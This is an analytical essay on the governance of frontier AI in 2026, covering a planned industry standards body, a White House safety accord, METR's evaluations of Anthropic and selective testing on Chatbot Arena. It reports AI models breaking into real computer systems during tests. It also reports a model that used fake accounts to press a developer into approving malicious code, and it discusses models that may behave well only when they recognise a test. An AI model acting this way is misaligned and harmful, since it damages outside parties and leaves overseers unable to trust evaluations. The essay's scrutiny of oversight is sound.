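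Peers's *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* lists rivals such as OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella among the idea's supporters. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all wanted outside testing before release and a body that could limit access to dangerous models. Some officials privately agreed that the government could not stay out entirely, because fears about hacking had already forced them to improvise rules twice that summer. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reports that the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA within days of Hassabis's essay.

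In early August, large AI companies met officials at the White House to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the resulting rulebook stayed private, which displeased smaller developers.

Officials drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator, but the order stalled. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn) attributes this to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says the order won too little support inside the administration. Both explanations could be true, since officials may have listened to the two executives. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg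 advised Trump against a standards body.

According to 李, the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government got more involved. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three were already in talks when Amodei publicly called for slower AI development on 12 September. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of the year or early in 2027.

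This order of events makes it unlikely that the companies invented the authority to escape a federal regulator. They had asked for a regulator and went ahead with the authority when they didn't get one. They may still have found that they preferred working without a federal regulator.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and executives of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball calls what appears to be the same agreement the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

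Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
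4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The third layer resembles a management certificate such as ISO/IEC 42001, because the auditor examines the controls and does not have to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. The companies also hire the auditors and appoint the directors, and nobody outside a company gains the power to stop the release of its models.

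Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties and Duball reports no enforcement mechanism. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads the accord as formal approval of self-regulation, though the accord's text mentions possible future laws. Amodei and Zuckerberg both described it as a start, but they probably had different next steps in mind. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the self-regulation but says it leaves other questions unanswered.

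The courts could still give the accord some force. OpenAI faces a class action over a break-in by its AI agents at Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and code. If such a case depends on how a careful developer behaves, lawyers could point to the four layers that six leading companies have endorsed. A developer without an outside auditor might then find it harder to defend itself, whether or not it signed the accord.

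The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. This gives the United States two possible venues for the same work, one with three founding companies and another with six. Meta and Nvidia have a voice in the second, so they have reason to prefer it.

### How FINRA works

FINRA is private, but American law gives it power over its members. Under the Securities Exchange Act, almost every firm that trades securities for the public must join a registered association. FINRA is the only one, so a broker that dislikes its rules cannot simply resign and keep trading for the public.

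FINRA drafts its own rules and files them with the SEC. The SEC publishes them for comment and must approve most of them before they take effect, although some routine changes apply at once. It can also amend FINRA's rules itself. FINRA inspects its members and can fine, suspend or expel a firm, or bar an individual from the industry. Firms and individuals can appeal these penalties to the SEC and then to a federal court.

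The industry pays for FINRA, but public governors must outnumber industry representatives on its board. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that this safeguard can weaken if the public governors' interests gradually change.

FINRA's fines are effective because membership is compulsory. A broker that earns $10 million a year would pay a $1 million fine, because expulsion would end its business. If a voluntary AI authority imposed the same fine on a developer whose membership was worth $600,000 in customers' trust, the developer would do better to resign. A voluntary body cannot collect a fine larger than the value of belonging to it, unless a contract or a law keeps the member from leaving.

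### The plan compared with FINRA

The companies have adopted the FINRA model without the legal backing that FINRA has. In the table, "undecided" means the working group was still discussing the matter in September, and "not reported" means the published accounts of the plan do not cover it.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Planned authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Membership** | Compulsory for almost all brokers | Voluntary review, later a condition of release in the US | Undecided |
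| **Government oversight** | SEC | Federal | None planned |
| **Board** | Public governors outnumber industry | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Composition not reported |
| **Funding** | Industry | Mostly industry | Not reported |
| **Inspection** | FINRA examines firms | Tests models with federal agencies and national laboratories | Undecided whether it tests models itself |
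| **Auditors** | Not its main task | Encourages outside auditors | Sets their qualifications |
| **Sanctions** | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Eventually, no US release for a model that fails | Not reported |

The authority would also write rules for reporting safety incidents and turn the developers' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models for the government, but some members of the working group think it has too few resources. 李 reports that the group has not decided how the two bodies would divide the work.

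金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the companies have also discussed who should run the authority, and that they approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June 2026, about becoming chief executive. Other names discussed included Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation who also sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, were possible scientific advisers. A chief executive whom both parties trust could help the authority survive a change of government, but it is unclear from the names how much independence the founders would allow that person.

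### Where the founders could keep control

The definition of a frontier model is the first choice that divides power, because it determines which companies the rules cover. The authority would set the benchmarks itself. According to 李, Meta and many open-source developers would probably avoid the first round of evaluations but could come under the rules as their models improve. They would avoid some costs at first but might later have to follow rules that others had written.

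Hassabis's two stages make this more important. A developer that ignores the body loses little while review is voluntary, but loses access to the American market once passing the tests is a condition of release. The founders would have shaped the tests during the first stage, when other companies had less reason to take part. Someone who looked only at the voluntary stage would miss the later coercion.

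Control over the authority's rules depends less on who holds the board seats than on the majority needed to change a rule. Suppose three of nine board members come from the founders and six from outside. If a change takes five votes, the outsiders can make it alone, but if it takes seven, the three founders can block it by voting together. The outsiders then could not amend even a test that the founders had written before the board first met. Moe describes the same blocking power in government.

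A later member's rights depend on similar details. The founders could give a newcomer a vote after one year or after five, and could charge a flat fee or a share of revenue. A flat fee of $5 million would be 0.05 per cent of revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion and 5 per cent for one that takes in $100 million. FINRA's founders could not have settled such terms entirely alone, because the government reviews FINRA's rules.

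Funding the authority gives the founders influence even if they have no votes. If three companies each pay a third of a $300 million budget, one can remove $100 million by resigning. The authority's staff would know this when they judged that company's model. FINRA runs less of this risk because a broker that resigns can no longer be a broker.

The authority's certification of auditors could matter beyond its own members, because it could supply the first widely known standard for the yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028. If the authority certified only auditors who had already worked with a frontier developer, the founders would have decided who got that experience by choosing whom to hire, even though the rule would sound like a reasonable requirement. They could then shape the market for the Illinois audits through a rule that no Illinois legislator had voted on.

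### Separating the rules from the testing

The Council on Foreign Relations published its design advice in July, when federal oversight still seemed likely. It compares industry funding to the way credit-rating agencies were funded before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated their bonds. The comparison fits best if developers can choose among several auditors, since a strict auditor may lose customers. A single authority that everyone must use risks less by being strict, but members of the planned authority might be free to leave.

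The Council's main remedy is to separate three jobs: writing the specifications, running the testing equipment and evaluating the models. Only funders outside the industry should pay for the specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. AI companies could pay for shared equipment, perhaps through MLCommons.

Funding the specifications separately from the testing answers Hassabis's best argument for industry funding, that skilled staff and computing power are expensive. If the specifications cost $10 million a year and the testing $200 million, a government or charity could keep company money out of the specifications by paying less than 5 per cent of the total. The planned authority would instead combine standard-setting with the certification of auditors, and perhaps with testing.

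Separate funding would not solve every problem the Council raises. A body with early access to every leading model would attract spies, and its findings could be national secrets. FINRA offers no precedent for handling such information, and a private authority without a government supervisor would be less able to protect it. Foreign governments may hesitate to accept an American industry body's judgement, and the public may distrust a body that tests for cyberattacks but ignores jobs and privacy.

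The Council's fourth concern is that evaluators cannot be independent if companies decide what access they get. Its fifth is that the science of testing frontier models is not yet settled. Benchmarks become too easy, and a certificate is weak evidence about a model that its developer later changes. Hassabis would update the tests perhaps every quarter, which would help but would also give whoever controls the tests more opportunities to favour one developer.

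### Slowing down together

Functionalists can explain the authority well by pointing out that a developer that slows down alone loses business to its rivals. Suppose a delay for testing costs a developer 100 in lost sales but benefits each of the three founders, including the one that delays, by 40, because an accident with any frontier model would frighten all their customers.

| What the founders do | Result for a founder that delays | Result for a founder that does not |
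|---|---|---|
| **One delays** | −60 | 40 |
| **Two delay** | −20 | 80 |
| **All three delay** | 20 | — |

All three do better if everyone delays than if nobody does, but each would do better still if it alone skipped the delay. An authority that checks whether each company keeps its promise could make the agreement last. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk all supported Amodei's September call for a slowdown, which suggests that the companies recognise the problem. Such an authority could also make the agreement legally safer, since American antitrust law restricts deals between competitors to hold back products.

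The founders' choice of members fits this explanation less well. If a strong fourth developer stays outside and takes customers while the three wait, each of them might lose 130 instead of 100 from the delay, for a net loss of 10 even if all three keep the agreement. A body designed to slow the race should therefore try to include every developer close to the frontier, yet Meta may be outside the first round and nobody has reported xAI among the founders. A functionalist could answer that three willing companies can start sooner than six that disagree, and that the thresholds will bring in the others later.

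### The advantage of going first

On the power reading, the founders gain by setting the terms before other companies join or legislators act. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Gomez accepts that AI needs rules but objects to who writes them. Cohere competes with the founders, so it has its own interest in who writes the rules, but the question is still a fair one.

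A company could gain from founding the authority even if the authority prevented no accidents. Suppose a strict federal law would cost the company 10 and has a 50 per cent chance of passing, for an average cost of 5. Following the authority's standard would cost 3, but the authority's existence would persuade some legislators not to pass a law, cutting the chance of one to 20 per cent. If a law passed anyway, it would add 7, bringing the company's total cost to 10. The average cost with the authority is therefore 3 plus 20 per cent of 7, or 4.4, which is 0.6 less than without it.

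According to 李, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new institution, which may not solve the problem. The Forum already brings Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft together on safety, so a functionalist would need to explain why its members did not simply strengthen it. The new authority's ability to certify auditors or test models directly would be a reasonable explanation, but only if it ends up with real powers.

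Gruber's idea of go-it-alone power gives a more exact test than the word "cartel". The founders have this power if they would benefit from the authority even with no other members. In the delay example they lack it, because each founder loses 10 if a strong rival stays outside. They would need that rival, which could then bargain for better terms, as Knight expects. If large customers bought only from developers that met the authority's standard, however, the founders could gain without the rival. The rival might then join to keep those customers, even though it would have preferred no authority.

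So far the evidence supports parts of both readings. Hassabis wanted federal supervision and open-source representatives on the board. A company that only wanted to control its rivals would need neither. Yet a small group is discussing the membership rules, the thresholds and the leadership before most of the affected companies have a vote. The founders may want an authority because of a shared danger, but its rules may still suit them because they began discussing them before the others.

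### Who weakened federal oversight?

Moe traces weak agencies partly to compromises with opponents whose votes the supporters need. Zuckerberg and Huang had no votes, but an executive order needs the president's approval, so they could have blocked the agency by persuading him or senior officials. If 李's account is correct, they blocked it before any compromise could weaken it.

The accord is closer to the kind of compromise Moe describes. The heads of Meta and Nvidia opposed a federal regulator but signed a text with no fines, licences or public inspector. Supporters of stronger rules obtained outside audits and a reference to future laws. The text committed neither side to much, and each could expect to win later.

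Moe's theory helps to separate two effects of losing the supervisor. The founders face one less check, because no official has to approve their rules. The plan also lost the public authority that could have made those rules binding on everyone else. Developers outside the group are therefore freer than they would have been under Hassabis's full proposal, and people whom a dangerous model might harm have less protection.

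Moe's argument also applies, less obviously, to protection from future governments. An executive order would have given a regulator little protection, because the next president could revoke it, whereas a private authority would survive an election. Anthropic might particularly value this, since its relations with the Trump administration are so poor that Basu calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman". But the companies had wanted federal supervision at first, so protection from politicians was probably a consolation rather than their original aim.

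The accounts of the stalled order omit its clauses, who asked for them and which ones Zuckerberg and Huang disliked. They also rely on unnamed people, some of whom may have wanted to blame Meta and Nvidia. The administration might have dropped the order without any lobbying, because Trump already opposed new AI rules. Successive drafts with each company's comments would help show whether lobbying stopped the order. Without them, Moe's theory is a plausible but unproven explanation of the lost oversight.

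### What a binding law would change

The aviation-style regulation that Amodei suggested in June would probably need an act of Congress. A law could require frontier developers to submit to outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make developers wait 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The waiting period would directly address the disadvantage of slowing down alone. If a developer is 60 days ahead of its nearest rival, waiting 90 days alone would put it 30 days behind, but if both must wait, it keeps its lead. Over four generations of models, the rule would add about a year. A law could impose the wait on American companies that would never join a voluntary authority, though not on a Chinese developer that trains its models in China.

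A law like this one would also change who decides. The founders of the planned authority write its standards, and a member can leave. Under the law, Congress would set the duties and the government could stop a training run against the company's wishes. A company that wanted only to keep control of the rules would have little reason to support this. But a company risks little by asking for a law when the president opposes it, and a law can still favour the companies best able to comply.

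Moe would expect such a bill to weaken in Congress, because its supporters would need votes from members who prefer self-regulation. Those members might demand that developers be allowed to comply by following the authority's standards, much as European companies can by following harmonised standards. The authority's early choices about thresholds and auditors would then have legal force, even for companies that had refused to join.

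## Who chooses the tests of frontier models and who sees the results

If Congress required outside testing, somebody would still have to choose the tests and decide who sees the results. An evaluation regime determines at least five things: which risks the tests cover, who writes the tests, what access the evaluators get, who may publish the results, and what happens after a bad result. Who makes these decisions depends on who does the testing.

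| | Outside evaluator the developer lets in | UK and US government institutes | European Commission under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risks covered** | Mostly the developer | Institute and developer, by agreement | The Act and the Code of Practice |
| **Author of the tests** | Developer, evaluator or both | Mostly the institute | The Commission or experts it appoints |
| **Access** | Developer | Developer, by agreement | The Commission can demand it |
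| **Publication** | Depends on the contract | Institute, within the agreement | The Commission, within confidentiality rules |
| **After a bad result** | Developer, under its own safety policy | Developer, after the institute's advice | The Commission can restrict the model or impose a fine |

In the first column, the developer makes most of the decisions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, sets out the dangers the company considers and its reasons for thinking them small. Anthropic also wrote the thresholds meant to trigger stronger precautions, and it had changed two of them since its previous report. Outsiders can comment, but they start from the company's framing.

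### The developer's information advantage

Economists call it a principal-agent problem when one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose conduct it cannot fully observe, as a patient relies on a surgeon. With frontier AI, the public is the principal and the developer is the agent. An evaluator is supposed to monitor the developer for the public, but it is usually the developer who grants the evaluator access.

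Anthropic's statements about how much AI has sped up its research show how large the gap between public and private disclosures can be. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic thought the true figure was probably lower but could plausibly be above two. The evaluation group METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it would have given readers a different impression than the private version.

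A functionalist would say that this gap hurts the developer too, so honest developers will want credible tests. Suppose buyers would pay 9, 6 and 3 for three models if they knew how safe each one was. With no published results, they pay the average, 6, for each. The developer of the safest model publishes its results and gets 9. Buyers now value the other two models at 4.5 on average, so the developer of the middle model publishes as well and gets 6. Buyers can then infer that the last model is worth 3, so the safety of all three becomes known without a law requiring disclosure.

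This works only if buyers trust the results and care about the danger being tested for. A bank, for example, does not pay more for a chatbot just because the chatbot would be useless to a terrorist.

A developer can also discover problems while preparing to share test records with an outside evaluator. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems, and disclosed three in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, the company noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

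On the power reading, the developer's main advantage is that it sets the evaluator's choices. Suppose an evaluation is worth 10 to the public if all its evidence is published, 6 if only its conclusions are published, and 0 if it never takes place. A developer that controls access can offer only the second option or nothing, and an evaluator who wants to inform the public will accept the second. The developer has kept full publication from being considered, as with the street lamp that never came before the council. This differs from Moe's robbery because nobody has lost anything they had before.

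The developer can also influence what an evaluator writes without asking for any changes. If a harsh passage would do 5 units of good today but carry a 30 per cent chance of losing future access worth 20 units, the expected loss is 6 units, so the evaluator does better by leaving the passage out. METR acknowledges a version of this problem, noting that criticising redactions could affect its access to companies.

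### The October review of misalignment

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments since 2025. Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's later *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) then updated the review and expected Anthropic to change the public version of its report accordingly. An evaluator with no formal authority can therefore get a company to revise its argument, at least when the company cares what the evaluator thinks.

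The review of 20 October 2026 covered misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented and says that no conclusion changed.

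The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Unpublished examples also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

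Their main reservation was that they were not confident Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and an assessment clears every safe model and nine in ten of the dangerous ones. A model that passes still has about a 9 per cent chance of being dangerous, compared with 10 per cent before the assessment. If customers or legislators treat a pass as proof of safety and relax other precautions, the public could be worse off than with no assessment.

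### The November assessment of AI research

METR got much more access for its next project. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. The data also included internal forecasts and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, according to METR statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of their models.

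METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. The main public evidence is an index combining scores from many benchmarks, on which progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

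Access to unreleased models changed the estimate, which Mowshowitz notes had been about 1.7 before recent internal models were added. With public models alone, one could still argue that there had been a single jump rather than a general acceleration.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table describing what it had seen but could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so a second opinion on it would be especially useful.

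Anthropic said it made the cuts to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A functionalist can accept this, because publishing the details of faster methods might speed up a race that is dangerous for everyone. But these details are also trade secrets, so a company that cared only about its lead would have made much the same cuts. Showing the full evidence confidentially to a congressional committee or another qualified reviewer would help to distinguish the motives, because outsiders could check METR's judgement without rivals learning anything. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company, which would make disclosure compulsory.

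Midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. This decision is harder to explain by the danger of helping rivals, who would probably learn less from that ratio than from a training method. The public could use the ratio to judge whether the company does as much safety work as it suggests. Anthropic may have had an ordinary reason, such as a shortage of time, but METR had to follow its decision and leave the question alone.

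METR used the same access to review separately what Anthropic had told the public about automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. METR could publicly disagree about the threshold, but only Anthropic could declare that it had been met, and Anthropic's policy determined what followed.

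### How independent the evaluators are

On 15 October, five days before the misalignment review appeared, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of an employee. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that the team's six members get company hardware and office space and can use internal systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that the company cannot veto their conclusions. This improves on the terms of the October review, over which Anthropic had a veto, but it may matter less than it sounds. Anthropic cut nothing from that review, and in November METR could publish its conclusions but not most of the evidence for them.

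The subject of the evaluation probably explains more of the difference than the contract does. In an earlier pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, the redactions covered parts of a checklist and some longer extracts of the model's reasoning. METR's Lucas Sato wrote that they did not affect the conclusions. Redactions seem to become a serious problem when the evaluator asks how a company improves its models, which is also the information with the most commercial value.

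SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to the people it evaluates and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. During the November assessment, one team member discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work, though an accountant auditing a bank would face stricter rules.

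METR published unwelcome findings about Anthropic in May, October and November despite its closeness to the company. Gyges' point about authority is harder to answer. A bank cannot dismiss its government supervisors, whereas Anthropic let METR in by choice and could presumably decline to renew the arrangement. Doing so would damage Anthropic's reputation, especially now that it has announced the arrangement so publicly.

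Who pays the evaluators is a separate problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Even if Anthropic's whole billion went to Accenture, $200 million a year would be about 0.3 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue of some $70 billion. The money would matter far more to Faculty, the AI unit within Accenture that leads the work. Accenture also helps other companies deploy AI, so it has customers who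 would prefer to hear that the models are safe.

The company concedes in the same announcement that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, which gives the early arrangements unusual influence. If other developers copy a routine that Anthropic, METR and Accenture work out, it may become the accepted method before any committee has discussed it. State audit laws or an industry body that certifies auditors could then build on it. Knight describes informal rules that begin this way, in separate bargains between a strong party and its partners.

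Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies seldom make standard claims that an auditor could verify. A good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that training taught the model to do well on the benchmark. If so, other researchers need to see the evidence to develop the methods, and an evaluator's private judgement is no substitute. This functionalist argument against secrecy also implies that redactions do more harm in a young field than in an established one like accounting, where outsiders at least know what the auditor was supposed to check.

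### Government testing

A government institute does not need a developer's money, and its staff can use classified knowledge about weapons that a private evaluator may never see. But it still needs the developer to give it access to the model. In August 2024 the American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Center still works with developers on a voluntary basis. It can advise a developer to delay a release, but it has no legal power of its own to stop one.

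The UK AI Security Institute also relies on developers' cooperation. The British government founded it in 2023 without giving it statutory powers. The institute and its American counterpart jointly tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) notes that in September 2026 it was still unclear how much authority government evaluators would have, while the companies were choosing outside evaluators themselves.

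Even without powers, a public institute is better placed to contradict a developer than an evaluator who hopes to be invited back. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a British test in which the model created fake accounts and used them to press a real software developer into approving malicious code. The institute and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The cause might be improved training or the models' ability to recognise a test. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every evaluation and still be dangerous.

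The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm from the incident, according to Bot Mutiny. But the software developer had not agreed to take part in the test. The owners of the systems that Anthropic's models entered during the four earlier incidents had not agreed either. In those incidents, a contractor's error had connected supposedly sealed-off tests to the internet. Safety testing also exposes outsiders to some of its risks, whether a company or a government runs it.

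The European Commission has powers that neither institute has. It can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or through independent experts, and fine a developer that refuses access. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. These powers reduce the developer's control over access, but the developer still knows more about the model than officials, who have to know what to ask for. In ordinary cases developers also choose their own evaluators. This includes the qualified outside evaluators that signatories of the Code of Practice promise, with some exceptions, to bring in for the most capable models.

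Governments are also limited by the shortage of experts. METR partners with the British institute and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, so the public bodies draw on some of the same people as the companies. This is understandable when so few people can do the work, but it means that evaluations by different organisations may not be fully independent of one another.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

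Rules about testing can favour some developers even when the tests are public and anyone can enter. On Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley started in 2023, visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A formula like the one for chess ratings turns the votes into scores. The public writes the questions and judges the answers, which seems to leave companies very little room to choose what the test measures.

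*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that a few large companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

A company can gain from chance alone by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. If 27 versions are equally good, but luck moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points above the true level on average. A company that tests one version and publishes the result gets no such bonus. The operators of a ranking could remove the bonus by scoring the released model only on votes cast after its release.

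The researchers also found unequal access to data. The Arena showed visitors the large companies' closed models more often and removed fewer of them from the ranking. As a result, OpenAI had received an estimated 20.4 per cent of the data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7 per cent. This data helps a company train for the test. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent.

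The operators replied that the study contained factual errors and questionable analysis. They said that anyone could submit models, and that a company that chose to test fewer had not been treated unfairly. They also saw no sense in publishing scores for unreleased models that nobody else could check. That is reasonable for any one model, but it doesn't address the complaint about selection, because readers need to know how many versions a company tested to get its published score. The rule was the same for everyone, but only a company that could afford to build 27 versions could take full advantage of it.

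Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies that did best under these rules, and others came from universities. Cohere's interest is a reason to check the calculations, though they could still be correct. The operators had the data to check them.

The operators had begun to make some changes before the study appeared. In April 2025 Meta reached second place with a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, but the publicly released version later ranked far lower. The operators said Meta had not interpreted their policy as they expected, and they tightened it. After the study they indicated that they would revise how often the ranking shows each model. They also turned the project into a company, which raised $100 million from investors in May 2025. The company now has to earn a return from the ranking, and its most likely customers are the most prominent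 companies that enter models in it.

The study recommended that the operators stop letting developers withdraw a score after submitting a model, and that they limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. In the example above, publishing the best of three would add about 8 points to the score instead of 20. Small developers would gain from the limit without building anything, and the few companies that had been testing dozens of versions would lose from it.

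## Who gains and who loses from the rules

A limit on private leaderboard tests would help small developers that had no part in writing it. Helping to draft a rule, getting the text one wanted and benefiting once it applies are different things, but people on both sides of the argument often treat evidence of one as proof of another.

The large technology companies on JTC 21 could not persuade it to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged, despite their numbers. Taking part probably still helps them. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often starts with an empty page. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it and "set the frame", and the closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to change.

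A group can also get the text it wants without drafting it. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds*, a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, asks lawmakers to exempt small companies based on their revenue, not their spending on training. New York's final law does this, though the firm's arguments may not have been the reason. The firm may still think its startups would be better off with no law.

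Whether a rule makes anyone better off depends on the baseline. Suppose a company earns 100 with no rule, 97 under a rule that others wrote and 99 under one based on its own procedures. By drafting the rule, the company gains 2 compared with the rule it would otherwise have faced, but it loses 1 compared with no rule. Critics who say the company profited from writing the rule and lobbyists who say the rule costs it money can therefore both be right.

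### The fixed-cost argument

The usual argument that rules favour large companies is that much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Suppose writing and updating a safety framework and paying an outside assessor costs $5 million a year, whatever the developer's size.

| Annual revenue | $5 million as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| **$50 million** | 10% |
| **$500 million** | 1% |
| **$10 billion** | 0.05% |
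| **$65 billion** | 0.008% |

The last row is roughly Anthropic's annual rate of revenue in August 2026, as reported by Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. Compared with no rule, each of the four companies loses $5 million. But the smallest would have to raise its prices by about 10 per cent to recover the money, while the largest would need only a negligible increase. If the smallest then closed and its customers brought the largest an extra $6 million in profit, the largest would end up $1 million better off than with no rule.

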